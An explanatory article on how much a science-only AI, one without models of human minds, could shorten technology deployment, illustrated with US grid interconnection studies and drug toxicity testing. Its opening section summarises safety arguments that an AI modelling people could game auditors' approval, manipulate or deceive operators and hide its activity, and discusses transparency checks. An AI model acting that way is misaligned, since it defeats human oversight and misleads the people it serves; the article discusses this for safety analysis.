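# Which stages of deploying a new technology a science-only AI could speed up

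## What a science-only AI is and how to sort the stages of deployment

A science-only AI is an AI that works on science, engineering and mathematics and has no internal model of how people think and behave or what they want. Nobody has yet built a capable one. The idea comes from AI safety research, where some people regard knowledge of human minds as one of the more dangerous things an advanced system could acquire.

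A science-only AI's appeal depends on the benefits it could still bring, such as medicines, energy and materials, but it takes more than a working design to deliver them. A promising drug has to go through toxicity tests, patient trials, regulatory review and manufacturing before pharmacists can dispense it. A reactor that works on paper needs a licence, a site, a grid connection and years of construction. Each step between a working design and its use in the world is a deployment stage, and the time from the working design to widespread use is the time-to-impact. Part of that time is spent on calculation, much of which a science-only AI could plausibly take over. The rest is mostly spent waiting for physical and biological processes, such as concrete setting or tumours growing or shrinking, or for people to make decisions.

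### Why leave out human models

A science-only AI lacks a human model. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant used this term for any model that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, choices or approval. They also used it for models that predict or imitate other parts of human thought and behaviour. One of their examples is a program that predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

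Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about auditing. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transit system. Engineers first test the AI on invented city data, and it returns sensible-looking designs with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should trust those designs depends on whether the AI has a human model. A design that looks good to a human examiner is usually good, but not always, and an AI that can predict the examiner's approval may settle on one that merely looks good. If the AI knows only about trains and roads, a good appearance is better evidence of a good design. They compare this to an exam, where marks reflect knowledge of the subject if students study the subject, but increasingly reflect skill at passing exams if they study past papers.

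Leaving out human models reduces this problem but does not remove it. When engineers reject an odd design, repair the system and try again, the cycle favours systems whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is milder because it acts only between rounds of repair, whereas a system with a human model can optimise for approval every time it runs.

The other reason is the risk of manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of people can work out which mistakes they tend to make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does, which helps it hide its activity or influence them. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that, among possible designs, a system that models people accurately is close to one that uses the model against them, so a modest bug could produce the second when its builders intended the first. A buggy system that knows only chemistry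 can still do harm, but it is less likely to do so by deceiving its operators. They do not call these arguments decisive, and they concede that a system without human models is harder to use and that it is harder to specify tasks for it.

A year later, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2020) described a way to build such a system, under the name STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what a neural network is computing from its internal activity, to check that the model is not reasoning about anything else. This check matters because a model trained only on such problems may still reason about other things. Checking whether a model reasons about people at all is also probably easier than judging whether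 its reasoning about them has an innocent purpose.

Hubinger acknowledged four weaknesses. A STEM AI pushed to the limit of capability would probably pursue goals that conflict with people's, so its safety depends on the confinement holding. A model that considers only permitted problems could still create another model that considers forbidden ones. A STEM AI could not help researchers align later AI systems with human wishes, since its safety comes from not thinking about humans. Confinement could also severely limit what the system is good for. But Hubinger named protein folding, nanotechnology and curing major illnesses as areas where a pure STEM system might still bring enormous gains. Curing illness fits that list only partly, because although finding the molecule may well be a STEM problem, getting it into patients takes volunteers, doctors and a regulator.

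*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that leaves out goals and actions, whereas a science-only AI leaves out models of humans. *AI and World Models* (2026) assumes that the Scientist AI's theories would cover people's social and mental lives.

### Livers, tumours and patients

The ban on human models does not rule out medicine, because it covers how people think and behave, not the chemistry and tissue of their bodies. A science-only AI is allowed to predict whether a compound will kill liver cells at a given dose, or how fast a tumour will shrink, but not whether a patient will agree to join a trial, keep taking the tablets in the third month or admit to having stopped.

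The reasons for avoiding human models explain why the line runs there. Kumar and Garrabrant's audit problem arises when the system's knowledge overlaps with the judgement that people use to check it, and a liver plays no part in the checking. Nor does knowing how a liver breaks down paracetamol help anyone to talk a supervisor round. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, makes a related point about science in general: nature may be hard to understand, but it does not set out to mislead the experimenter. A prediction about tissue can therefore face a measurement that is indifferent to the outcome. (The ban offers no protection against misuse. A system that predicts which compounds destroy livers would interest a poisoner too.)

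Some cases are borderline. A model of how a drug binds to receptors in the brain concerns the body, while a model of how the same drug changes a person's choices concerns conduct. Pain is harder to classify because painkiller trials usually measure it by asking patients to rate it, so the results depend partly on how people describe what they feel. A science-only AI could analyse the ratings as numbers, but it could not predict how a nervous patient, or one eager to please the doctor, would answer.

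### The stages between a design and its use

The usual deployment stages run roughly as follows, though the order varies and several can overlap:

- tests in the laboratory, on animals or on a prototype;
- trials in patients, or a demonstration at full scale;
- safety evidence, followed by acceptance, which is a regulator's or operator's decision to rely on a technical result;
- the choice of a site, public consultation and permits;
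- the setting up of manufacture;
- construction, and connection to existing systems such as the grid;
- training for the people who will use the technology, and its gradual uptake.

Few technologies pass through all of them. A power line, for example, needs public consultation about its route but not the animal tests that a drug needs. The later stages can take years even when the product is software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training.

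Most of these stages mix several kinds of work, so the sorting has to apply to the tasks within each stage. A clinical trial, for example, involves calculating how many patients it needs, following them for months while the disease takes its course, and talking with each patient to get their consent.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) did a similar sorting for biomedicine in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They split research into nine tasks and classed one as physical (running the experiment) and the other eight as mainly cognitive. From a review of published results, they estimated that future AI might speed up cognitive tasks by as much as 100 times and physical ones by as much as 25 times. These are rough upper figures, and the eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that the design and running of experiments would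 speed up so much. The division is harder to apply to a science-only AI, because it groups ethics approval with data analysis as a cognitive task, even though Hebenstreit and colleagues call approval the most human-centred step of all. That grouping makes sense for a general-purpose AI, which can anticipate what a committee will ask for. An AI without human models can do the data analysis but needs someone else to deal with the committee.

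### Three questions for sorting a task

A division that suits a science-only AI has to ask about people directly. These questions do so:

1. Can someone specify the task, and check the result, without predicting what any person thinks or will do?
2. Would unlimited computing finish it sooner?
3. Does it end only when someone agrees, consents, decides or takes part?

A task is human-facing if it ends only when a person agrees or takes part, however much calculation went into preparing for it. Of the remaining tasks, those that computing cannot speed up are physical waiting. Tasks that computing can speed up are technical if nobody has to predict human behaviour to do or check them, and mixed if they need an assumption about human behaviour as an input.

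| Class | Free of predictions about people? | Faster with unlimited computing? | Ends only with consent or participation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical task | Yes | Yes | No | Calculating the flow on each line of a grid after a new plant connects |
| Physical waiting | Usually | No | No | Keeping a steel sample hot for a year to see whether it cracks |
| Human-facing task | Either | Either | Yes | Getting a landowner's agreement to a pylon in her field |
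| Mixed task | No | Yes | No | Sizing the trains of a new metro line for the passengers who will turn up |

The metro example is close to one that Kumar and Garrabrant give. They point out that a transit system exists for people to use, so it is hard to state the design problem without some information about those people. A planner can supply that information as a number, such as forty thousand passengers in the morning peak. The AI can take that number as given and can also rerun the design for thirty thousand or sixty thousand. It cannot judge which figure is right, so its answer is only as sound as the planner's guess.

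The computing question separates time spent thinking from time spent waiting. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates an agent that looks for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. The agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the most productive hypothesis available instead of picking at random, and each test takes a fixed time regardless of that intelligence. An agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to find every improvement within its reach when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. The two settings also differed in how rugged the landscape of possible improvements was, so test length may not explain the whole gap. Raising the probability of a best pick from 0.9 to 1 produced a gain of only 2 to 12 per cent across the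 scenarios.

The floor exists because Luuk assumed that intelligence never shortens a test, so the simulation illustrates the limit but does not prove that it applies to real tests. The simulation also models something like waiting for permission. When tests were quick, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. Adding an authorisation delay to ten of the steps cut that advantage to 2.8 times, because the intelligent agent spent little time on fruitless tests and the delays therefore made up a larger share of its total time.

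Real tests are sometimes less rigid than Luuk's. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated materials laboratory that reportedly cut the time for sintering (heating a powder until it fuses) from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes. How long a physical test takes depends on the procedure, and someone may find a quicker procedure or a calculation that makes the test unnecessary. A science-only AI could do that technical work. But the new method saves time only once the people responsible accept it in place of the old one, and getting them to accept it is a human-facing task.

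*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports opposing views on whether a sufficiently capable AI could also get through the human-facing tasks quickly. Those who expect rapid change think that superintelligent systems might overcome the normal barriers to adoption by adapting flexibly to each organisation and learning on the job. Those who doubt it point to robots, factories and infrastructure that nobody can produce overnight and, separately, to public resistance and political backlash. Even if the optimists are right about AI in general, their argument does not transfer easily to a science-only AI, because adapting to an organisation requires an understanding of the people in it, which such a system lacks.

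### Elapsed time and the critical path

How much sooner the technology will arrive depends on elapsed time, the calendar time from start to finish, so knowing a task's class is not enough to estimate it. Elapsed time can be very different from hours of work. For example, a form might take an hour to fill in and then sit in an office for six months.

Suppose a water company has a working design for a new treatment unit. Engineers need four months for the detailed calculations, and then a factory needs ten months to build the unit. The local council needs eighteen months to grant a permit but can start on the first day. Installation takes three months and cannot begin until the company has both the unit and the permit. The unit is ready after fourteen months and the permit after eighteen, so the company finishes after twenty-one months.

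Now an AI does the calculations in a day, which saves the engineers four months of work. The unit is ready after ten months but waits in a warehouse for eight more, so the company still finishes in month 21. The chain of steps that sets the finish date is called the critical path, and here it runs through the permit and the installation. Shortening a step off this path doesn't make the project finish sooner.

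A small change in the arrangement alters the answer:

| Arrangement | Finish with four months of calculation | Finish with one day of calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Permit takes 18 months and starts at once | Month 21 | Month 21 |
| Permit takes 18 months and cannot start until the calculations are done | Month 25 | Month 21 |
| Permit takes 8 months and starts at once | Month 17 | Month 13 |

The same AI saves four months if the council wants to see the calculations before it opens the file, or if the council is quick enough that the critical path runs through the calculations and the factory instead. In both cases, the calculations are on the critical path. So the value of a fast calculation depends on which steps can't start until it is done, and speeding up one step can never save more time than that step adds to the path.

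### What stands in for a science-only AI

This is harder to apply because there is no science-only AI to try out yet. Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, writes that the promise of a truly general scientific model "remains unfulfilled" and that most scientific models are tailored to a single field or type of data. King likewise finds that most AI systems in science automate one task. King had earlier worked on something close to a small version of a science-only AI, a robot scientist of the 2000s called Adam. It stored its biological knowledge in logical form, chose experiments to decide between competing hypotheses and carried them out with laboratory robotics. Adam used no language model, but its field was limited to the function of genes in yeast.

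The evidence therefore has to come from two substitutes, numerical solvers and specialised predictors. Numerical solvers are programs that solve the equations of physics, such as those for the currents in a grid or the neutrons in a reactor core. Specialised predictors are neural networks that learn from scientific data. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Neither kind has a human model, so when either does a task well, that is direct evidence that the task does not need one. But people still choose the problem, prepare the data and decide what counts as success. A capable science-only AI would presumably do more of that itself, so evidence from these tools may understate what it could achieve.

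General language models can already do much of this work by setting up problems, writing code and calling on solvers. Their weakness as a substitute for a science-only AI is that they learn from human text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a view that theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend, is a by-product of learning language at large scale and of further training for other tasks. The models may use this ability badly. One comparison is to a rock-paper-scissors player who correctly predicts that the opponent will play rock and then plays scissors. Even so, the prediction relies on a model of humans, which a science-only AI would have to do without.

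Whether the scientific skill could survive without the human text is an open question, but one experiment gives a hint. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speaking the Language of Science*, built LOGOS, which represents proteins, molecules, reactions and materials in a shared notation instead of ordinary language. They still started from the weights of general language models, the numbers set by earlier training. To test whether this helped, they had small versions design molecules to fit a pocket in a protein. Starting from random weights gave a docking score of −6.91, where lower means tighter predicted binding, and starting from the full language-model weights gave −7.43. Inheriting only the layer that represents individual words and symbols gave −6.78, slightly worse than random weights. Adding more ordinary text during later training also made the designs worse at all three model sizes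 tested.

Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from a general ability to handle long sequences. If so, it might not depend on knowing anything about people. But the evidence comes from one task with small models, and LOGOS keeps the inherited weights, including whatever they encode about people.

Anyone estimating what a science-only AI could speed up therefore has to state which kind of system the evidence comes from. Results from a solver or a specialised predictor apply to a science-only AI almost unchanged within that system's narrow field, but results from a language model apply only to tasks where knowledge of people probably played no part. Writing code for a grid simulation seems to be such a task. Drafting a safety report that a regulator finds convincing may not be, because a model trained on thousands of such reports has also learned something about what regulators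 like to read.

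## Connecting a power plant to the grid

A finished power plant cannot sell electricity until it connects to the grid. In the United States, the developer of a new solar farm, gas plant or battery submits an interconnection request to whoever runs the local transmission network and joins the queue of waiting projects. Engineers then do an interconnection study to work out how the plant would affect the existing lines and what it would cost to make room for it. Across much of the country, a regional grid operator runs this process under a tariff, a rulebook that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve. Three of these operators have started to automate parts of the work: PJM, which serves 13 states in the East and Midwest; MISO, in the middle of the country; and SPP, on the Great Plains.

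Projects typically wait years to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government laboratory that tracks the queues, published its latest figures in July 2026. The American Public Power Association reported from them that the median project that signed an interconnection agreement in 2025 had applied well over three years earlier, and the median project that began operating had applied more than five years earlier. (These are different projects, and not every region supplied data, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough guide to the time spent after signing.) Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13 per cent was running by the end of 2025 and 75 per cent had been withdrawn.

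Interconnection looks like a promising case for a science-only AI, because the core of an interconnection study is a physics calculation that numerical solvers already do. How much the AI would help depends on what else happens during the years it takes to connect a plant.

### The steps from application to construction

PJM studies projects in batches called cycles, and PJM (2026) describes each step in a manual for developers. A cycle starts when developers submit applications. PJM checks that each one contains the necessary technical data, a deposit and evidence that the developer controls the site.

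Engineers then build the base model, a computer model of the network in a future year. PJM makes separate versions for the summer peak, the winter peak and hours of light demand. It adds the upgrades already planned for earlier cycles and every project in the current one. This is a mixed task, because peak demand depends on how much electricity people will use, and the list of new plants depends on which developers will persist. PJM's rule is to assume that every project will go ahead. A science-only AI could use that assumption as easily as an engineer can. But most projects drop out, so the assumption is nearly always wrong, and much of the later work is correcting it.

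The engineers next do power-flow runs, which calculate how much power each line would carry given where plants feed it in and customers draw it out. Contingency runs repeat the calculation with a line, transformer or generator out of service, since the network has to keep working after the loss of any one of them. For some projects PJM also tests two losses in succession. The engineers record a violation wherever the flow exceeds what a piece of equipment can safely carry. Later phases also check voltage, short circuits (whether the breakers could interrupt the current from a fault) and stability (whether generators stay synchronized after a disturbance).

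For each violation, somebody has to choose an upgrade, such as a heavier cable or a new transformer. The engineers add it to the model and run everything again, because relieving one line can overload another. Finding an upgrade that works is a technical task, but the owner of the line still has to accept it, and what is accepted varies by region. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's operator reported making room for about 21,000 megawatts with automatic schemes that detect trouble on the grid and act on it, which can avoid the need to build. New England's operator sharply limits such schemes, although the physics is the same.

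PJM then divides the cost of each upgrade among the projects that helped cause the violation, in proportion to their contributions. The system impact study consists of the power-flow runs, the choice of upgrades and this division of costs. The arithmetic is easy once everyone accepts the formula, but developers can still dispute the result. RWE Clean Energy, for example, complained to FERC about a $71.6 million upgrade that PJM had assigned to it, and FERC denied the complaint in March 2026.

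PJM runs the system impact study three times, once in each of three phases. After Phases I and II, it publishes the costs and opens a decision point, when each developer must put down a further deposit or withdraw. During Phases II and III, the transmission owners (the utilities that own the lines) carry out facilities studies, which produce an engineering design for each upgrade, with a price, a construction schedule and a list of problems at the site. After Phase III, the developer, the transmission owner and PJM negotiate an agreement, the developer posts financial security for the upgrades, and construction can begin.

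| Step | Class | What mostly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Checking application data | Technical task | The amount of data, and developers' corrections |
| Building the base model | Mixed task | Gathering consistent data; assumptions about demand and dropouts |
| Power-flow, contingency and stability runs | Technical task | Computing and engineers' hours |
| Finding violations | Technical task | Computing |
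| Choosing upgrades | Technical task, followed by acceptance | Repeated runs, then the owner's review |
| Allocating costs | Technical task | Computing, unless someone disputes the bill |
| Decision points | Human-facing task | A fixed window |
| Facilities study | Mostly a technical task | Design work and information about the site |
| Agreement | Human-facing task | Negotiation and any legal dispute |
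| Construction | Physical waiting, with some human-facing tasks | Equipment, building work and permits |

A science-only AI could do more than half of the steps in connecting a power plant to the grid. But the engineers have to interrupt the technical steps to wait for the developers' decisions, and then repeat much of the work.

### How one withdrawal changes everyone's bill

Suppose a line can safely carry 1,000 megawatts and already carries 940 in the worst contingency. Three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each want to connect a 200-megawatt plant. Because of where the plants are, Alder's would add 100 megawatts to the line, Birch's 60 and Cedar's 40. The total would be 1,140 megawatts, so the line needs a $60 million upgrade.

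| Projects in the study | Flow on the line | Alder pays | Birch pays | Cedar pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I: all three | 1,140 MW | $30m | $18m | $12m |
| Phase II: Alder has left | 1,040 MW | – | $36m | $24m |
| Phase III: Birch has left too | 980 MW | – | – | $0 |

Alder withdraws at the first decision point. The line would still be overloaded, so the two remaining developers must split the cost of the same upgrade, and each now owes $36 million. Birch cannot afford that and withdraws at the second decision point. The line is now within its limit, so the upgrade is no longer needed and Cedar owes nothing for it. If Cedar had withdrawn over the $24 million bill, it would have abandoned a plant that could have connected without the upgrade.

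PJM's rules make it easier for Birch to leave. A developer that leaves at the second decision point gets its readiness deposits back if its upgrade costs have risen since Phase I by at least 25 per cent and by more than $10,000 per megawatt. Birch qualifies because its upgrade costs have doubled, rising by $90,000 per megawatt. The refund is fair to Birch, which could not have foreseen the increase, but it also makes another round of changes more likely.

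On a real network each plant affects many lines at once, so engineers have to solve the whole model again after every round of withdrawals. A fast solver makes each repeat quick. Engineers could also use it to show developers their bills under different combinations of withdrawals before they decide whether to withdraw. Three plants have only eight possible combinations, but for the 130 projects that reached the last phase of one PJM cycle, the number of combinations has 40 digits. Someone would have to pick out the likely ones by guessing which developers will withdraw.

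### What the rules fix and what they leave open

Faster computing saves time only if a phase can end as soon as its calculations are finished. PJM's rules mostly allow this for the studies. PJM commits to "reasonable efforts" to finish the three phases within 120, 180 and 180 days, so these are targets rather than fixed lengths. Under tariff text that PJM (2025) filed with FERC, the first decision point opens on the first business day after Phase I ends.

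Other waits would stay the same however fast the solver became:

- The decision points after Phases I and II each last 30 days.
- Phase I cannot start until 30 days after PJM has given developers the data for the base model. For the current cycle, PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026) put the release of the last models at 11 September, which made 11 October the earliest possible start.
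- PJM has to announce the expected date of the first decision point at least 30 days ahead, so Phase I can hardly take less than a month.
- Phase II cannot start until the previous cycle's last decision point has closed, and Phase III has to wait for the previous cycle's negotiations to end. A very fast cycle would catch up with the one in front and stop.

Only FERC can approve a change to these terms, and persuading it requires dealing with people. PJM also allows 60 days, which it can extend, for negotiating agreements.

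PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (July 2026) gives average times for Transition Cycle 1, the first full batch under the reformed process, and for the finished parts of Transition Cycle 2.

| Days, except in the last row | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's target for the phase | 120 | 180 | 180 |
| System impact study, Transition Cycle 1 | 120 | 183 | 152 |
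| System impact study, Transition Cycle 2 | 117 | 185 | – |
| Facilities study, Transition Cycle 1 | – | 136 | 152 |
| Facilities study, Transition Cycle 2 | – | 185 | – |
| Projects studied, Transition Cycle 1 | 306 | 216 | 130 |

An almost instant solver would have helped most in Phase I, which has no facilities study. In Phase III, the facilities studies took 152 days on average, exactly as long as the system impact studies. Speeding up the power-flow runs alone might therefore have saved nothing there, because the owners' engineers would still have been at work. (PJM may simply have counted both kinds of study to the end of the phase, in which case the match means less.)

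The studies also took up only part of the time. Phase I of Transition Cycle 1 began on 22 January 2024, and PJM counts withdrawals "following agreement" from 21 December 2025, 699 days later. The three system impact studies took 455 of those days. The other 244 went to decision points, negotiation and anything else between the phases.

Developers withdrew throughout PJM's Transition Cycle 1. PJM reports withdrawals by periods of up to about six months rather than by decision point. It counted 96 withdrawals in the period before Phase I, 32 from the start of Phase I to the following June, 67 in the six months after the first decision point, and 83 in the six months after the second. Developers who withdrew had spent an average of 536 days in the cycle.

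These periods leave out the last decision point, when developers had until 21 October 2025 to post full security, according to the American Public Power Association. Campbell and colleagues provide some of the missing data, reporting that PJM issued 130 agreements. By February 2026, developers had signed 76, and another seven had gone to FERC unsigned. PJM counted only seven further withdrawals between the agreement stage and the end of June.

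Militello (2026), in *Cycle Schedule Update*, told PJM's members in April that disputes over the cycle's agreements were still before FERC in two proceedings. PJM could not finish its second restudy of Phase III until FERC had resolved them all. A solver could presumably do that restudy quickly, but only once PJM knew which projects and terms to put into the model, and in April that depended on how FERC ruled.

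### Automation at MISO, SPP and PJM

MISO has gone furthest in automating the study itself. *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (Westphal, 2025) reports that MISO's tariff allows roughly a year from the start of Phase 1 to a signed agreement, but its cycles take three to four years. To catch up, MISO adopted SUGAR (Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables), a solver from Pearl Street Technologies. SUGAR can stand in here for a science-only AI because it is a numerical solver.

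Westphal, a manager at MISO, describes a loop that covers most of the technical steps. SUGAR adds project data from MISO's intake database to the planning model. It sets each plant's output, solves the power flow and screens for violations with a simplified calculation, then checks them with a full one. It then picks upgrades by published rules, allocates their costs, adds the upgrades to the model and repeats the process until no violations remain.

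MISO tested SUGAR on Phase 1 of its 2021 cycle, for which it already had results. In written answers to grid engineers' questions, published by the industry group ESIG, MISO said that SUGAR matched 99.2 per cent of the constraints the older software had identified. This is good evidence that SUGAR can replace the older software for this purpose, but it does not show that either program describes the real grid correctly. Even a small mismatch between the two programs can matter to a developer if it triggers an expensive upgrade.

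The speed claims need more care because they appear to compare the calendar time of a whole study phase with the time SUGAR needs to run. They also come from the software's vendor and its customer. Westphal's slides summarise the gain as months reduced to days, and MISO and Pearl Street used 600 days as the point of comparison. They said in the ESIG answers that the 600 days ran from the official start of Phase 1 of the 2021 cycle to that phase's final results, excluding Phase 2 and any restudy. MISO's timetable gives Phase 1 about 100 days.

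Elapsed times on later cycles are better evidence, and they also show a large gain. Campbell and colleagues report that MISO delivered Phase 1 results for the 2023 cycle in about 90 days, compared with more than two years for earlier cycles. According to RTO Insider's *MISO* (2026), MISO vice president Aubrey Johnson told the board in March that Phase 1 of the 2025 cycle took 54 business days. Smaller batches explain some of the gain. Phase 1 had 778 requests in the 2022 cycle and 351 in the 2023 cycle, and from 2025 MISO capped the capacity it would study in one cycle. But SUGAR also replaced engineers' manual work of compiling the models and choosing the upgrades, which Campbell and colleagues say had taken most of the time.

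The gain has not extended to the later phases. In the ESIG answers, MISO had no plans to use SUGAR in Phases 2 and 3, which include stability studies and studies of effects on neighbouring networks. It hoped instead that a quick Phase 1 would leave more of the year for them. Developers who dropped out late from the 2019 to 2021 cycles also forced restudies that delayed the cycles behind them. RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)* (2026) records another delay to the 2022 and 2023 cycles, and Campbell and colleagues found in June that MISO had pushed its dates back every month since January. They described the 2021 and 2022 cycles as apparently stuck. SUGAR as MISO uses it does not model the uncertainty that withdrawals create, though Pearl Street offers other software for that.

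Beth Soholt, who heads the Clean Grid Alliance, told MISO's members that some developers distrust SUGAR's results because they have difficulty reproducing them. MISO responds that it publishes its models, manuals and rules, and that developers can check the results with any power-flow software. Developers have reason to be wary, because the upgrade costs SUGAR assigns affect the payment they must make at the end of Phase 1, and they lose part of that payment if they later withdraw. Some also expect engineers to find errors in later phases, which would use up the time SUGAR saved. A developer who trusted the results might decide sooner, or at least not withdraw over a bill it believed was wrong, so distrust could itself lead to withdrawals and restudies.

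SPP's results are narrower but easier to interpret. Automation cut the time to build its base models from twelve weeks to two, and a new online system cut the average time to take in an application from ten hours to five. SPP says these tools were key to clearing its backlog. Its 2024 cycle of 345 projects is still due to take about a year and a half from the start of studies to agreements.

PJM's best-known tool, HyperQ, comes from Google's energy project Tapestry and helps staff review the data in applications. PJM does not present it as a power-flow solver. Its effect has not been measured yet, and PJM said in August 2026 that it would evaluate HyperQ during the current cycle. The dates do not suggest a large saving. PJM closed the application window on 27 April with 811 proposals and announced on 3 August, 98 days later, that 715 had qualified. Its timetable allows 91 days for the review.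 The announcement may have come a little after the review ended, and the work might have taken longer without HyperQ. PJM also has its own software for allocating costs and drafting agreements, but Campbell and colleagues give no time savings for it.

### Whether connection has become faster

Campbell and colleagues, of the consultancies Grid Strategies and Brattle, concluded in June 2026 that there was "not yet strong evidence that interconnection speed has improved." They wrote for Advanced Energy United, a trade association that wants quicker connections, so it has an interest in showing that problems remain. But they credit grid operators with clearing backlogs, and the national figures they had supported their conclusion. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025), the typical project completed in 2024 took 55 months from request to operation, compared with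 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026) gives a median of 60 months for 2025.

*Queues Are Healing* (2026), by the queue-tracking company Interconnection.fyi, found that the median time from request to operation fell from 5.5 years for plants that began operating in 2025 to 4.8 years for those that began in the first half of 2026. In one short reporting period that summer, Interconnection.fyi found a median of 2.55 years from request to agreement, but only 17 projects had signed. Automation can explain little of the improvement in the time to operation, because a plant that started up in early 2026 after 4.8 years had applied in about 2021, and MISO first used SUGAR on a live cycle in 2025. Any effect on plants reaching operation would take several more years to appear, so the lack of strong evidence in June does little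 to show that automation has failed.

The time projects wait before withdrawing responds sooner. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, down from 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. Interconnection.fyi attributes the drop to studies that identify unviable projects earlier and to reforms FERC ordered in 2023, which raised deposits and required developers to provide more evidence that they were ready. Its figures do not separate the effects of the studies from those of the reforms.

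Changing the rules may save more time than calculating faster under the current ones. SPP plans to work out upgrades before requests arrive and charge each developer a per-megawatt fee announced in advance. At the locations SPP has planned for, Birch's share of the upgrade costs would no longer double if Alder withdrew. SPP expects the process to take 180 days from the close of applications to a signed agreement, compared with at least 12 months now. FERC accepted the plan in March 2026, but SPP has not yet tested it on a full cycle, and a fee set too high could drive developers away.

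The grid operator in Texas already handles more of the congestion after a plant connects than other operators do, by cutting the plant's output when lines are full. According to a Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee summary of a bill to spread a similar approach, this saves about two years compared with the rest of the country. That figure comes from an advocate, and Texas differs from other states in more than its connection rules. Still, the physics is the same in Texas as elsewhere, so better calculation is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

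A science-only AI might make such reforms easier. Campbell and colleagues point out that developers currently join the queue partly to find out what a connection would cost, which fills it with projects that were never likely to go ahead. If anyone could get a reliable estimate in an hour, before applying, some of those requests would disappear, along with the restudies they cause. This is probably the strongest argument that fast studies could have a large effect. It depends on operators sharing their models and standing by the estimates, and an estimate made before the other applications arrive can't account for which projects will share the cost.

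### After the agreement

A signed connection agreement does not guarantee that a plant will open. Berkeley Lab found that more than 40 per cent of projects withdraw even after they have an agreement. In March 2026 MISO had 76 gigawatts of generation that had agreements but was not yet built, and RTO Insider reported that 42 gigawatts of it was at least three years late. Campbell and colleagues give a similar figure from MISO's tracker, 40.5 gigawatts, but describe it as delayed or under construction. PJM had 51 gigawatts with signed agreements in August.

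Both operators have published the reasons for delay, though in categories that only roughly correspond:

| Reason | PJM, changes to construction milestones, 2023–2025 | MISO, delays in its 2024 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and regulation | 29% | 18% |
| Equipment and supply chains | 23% | 8% |
| Transmission owner, including work on upgrades | 11% | 40% |
| Finance and power sales | Not listed separately | 19% |
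| Testing | 9% | Not listed separately |
| Other | 28%, on the developer's side | 15% |

The percentages don't reflect how long each delay lasted, so PJM's count gives a permit that is two months late the same weight as a transformer that is two years late. Even so, hardly any of the listed delays seem to come from a shortage of calculation. Local governments decide on permits, and opposition from residents can stop a project altogether. Manufacturers of electrical equipment have long backlogs. A developer who cannot find a buyer for the electricity may be unable to borrow. Some developers had to renegotiate their sales contracts because the queue had taken so long. A quicker study would have prevented that delay, which came years later and was recorded under a different reason.

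The upgrades themselves can take the longest. MISO and SPP have jointly planned five high-voltage lines along their shared border, which should allow 28.6 gigawatts of new plants to connect. In November 2024, FERC approved the plan for paying for the lines, which should enter service between 2031 and 2034. Better analysis can sometimes make construction unnecessary, as California's automatic schemes do. When a plant does need a new line, its owner has to secure the route and permits before construction can start.

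## Predicting the toxicity of a drug

Companies test whether a drug is toxic by giving it to animals, because nobody has equations for a liver or a whole body like those engineers use to calculate the flow on a power line. Forecasting the results of these tests from chemistry and biology is a technical task that a science-only AI could take on. How much time a good forecast would save depends on whether the animal study it replaces is holding up other work.

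### The studies and when they are due

Regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere agree on common testing rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes them as guidance, and companies can propose alternatives. FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2010) ties each toxicity study to the stage of human trials that it supports. (Trials usually start with a small group of people in phase 1 and end with large groups of patients in phase 3.)

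| Study | Length of dosing | Results due before |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system | Usually a single dose | The first dose in people |
| Damage to DNA | Short tests, mostly on bacteria and cells | The first dose for the basic test, phase 2 for the full set |
| Repeated doses, in a rodent and a non-rodent | As long as the human trial: at least 2 weeks, at most 6 months in rodents and 9 in non-rodents | The trial of that length |
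| Fertility | Several weeks, through mating | Large or long trials, such as phase 3 |
| Harm to the embryo | The period when organs form | Phase 3 in the US, usually earlier in Europe and Japan, if women who could become pregnant take part |
| Cancer | 2 years in rats, plus 6 months or 2 years in mice | The application to sell the drug |

The cancer studies generally apply to drugs that patients will take for at least six months in total. For some serious diseases, the company can finish the studies after approval.

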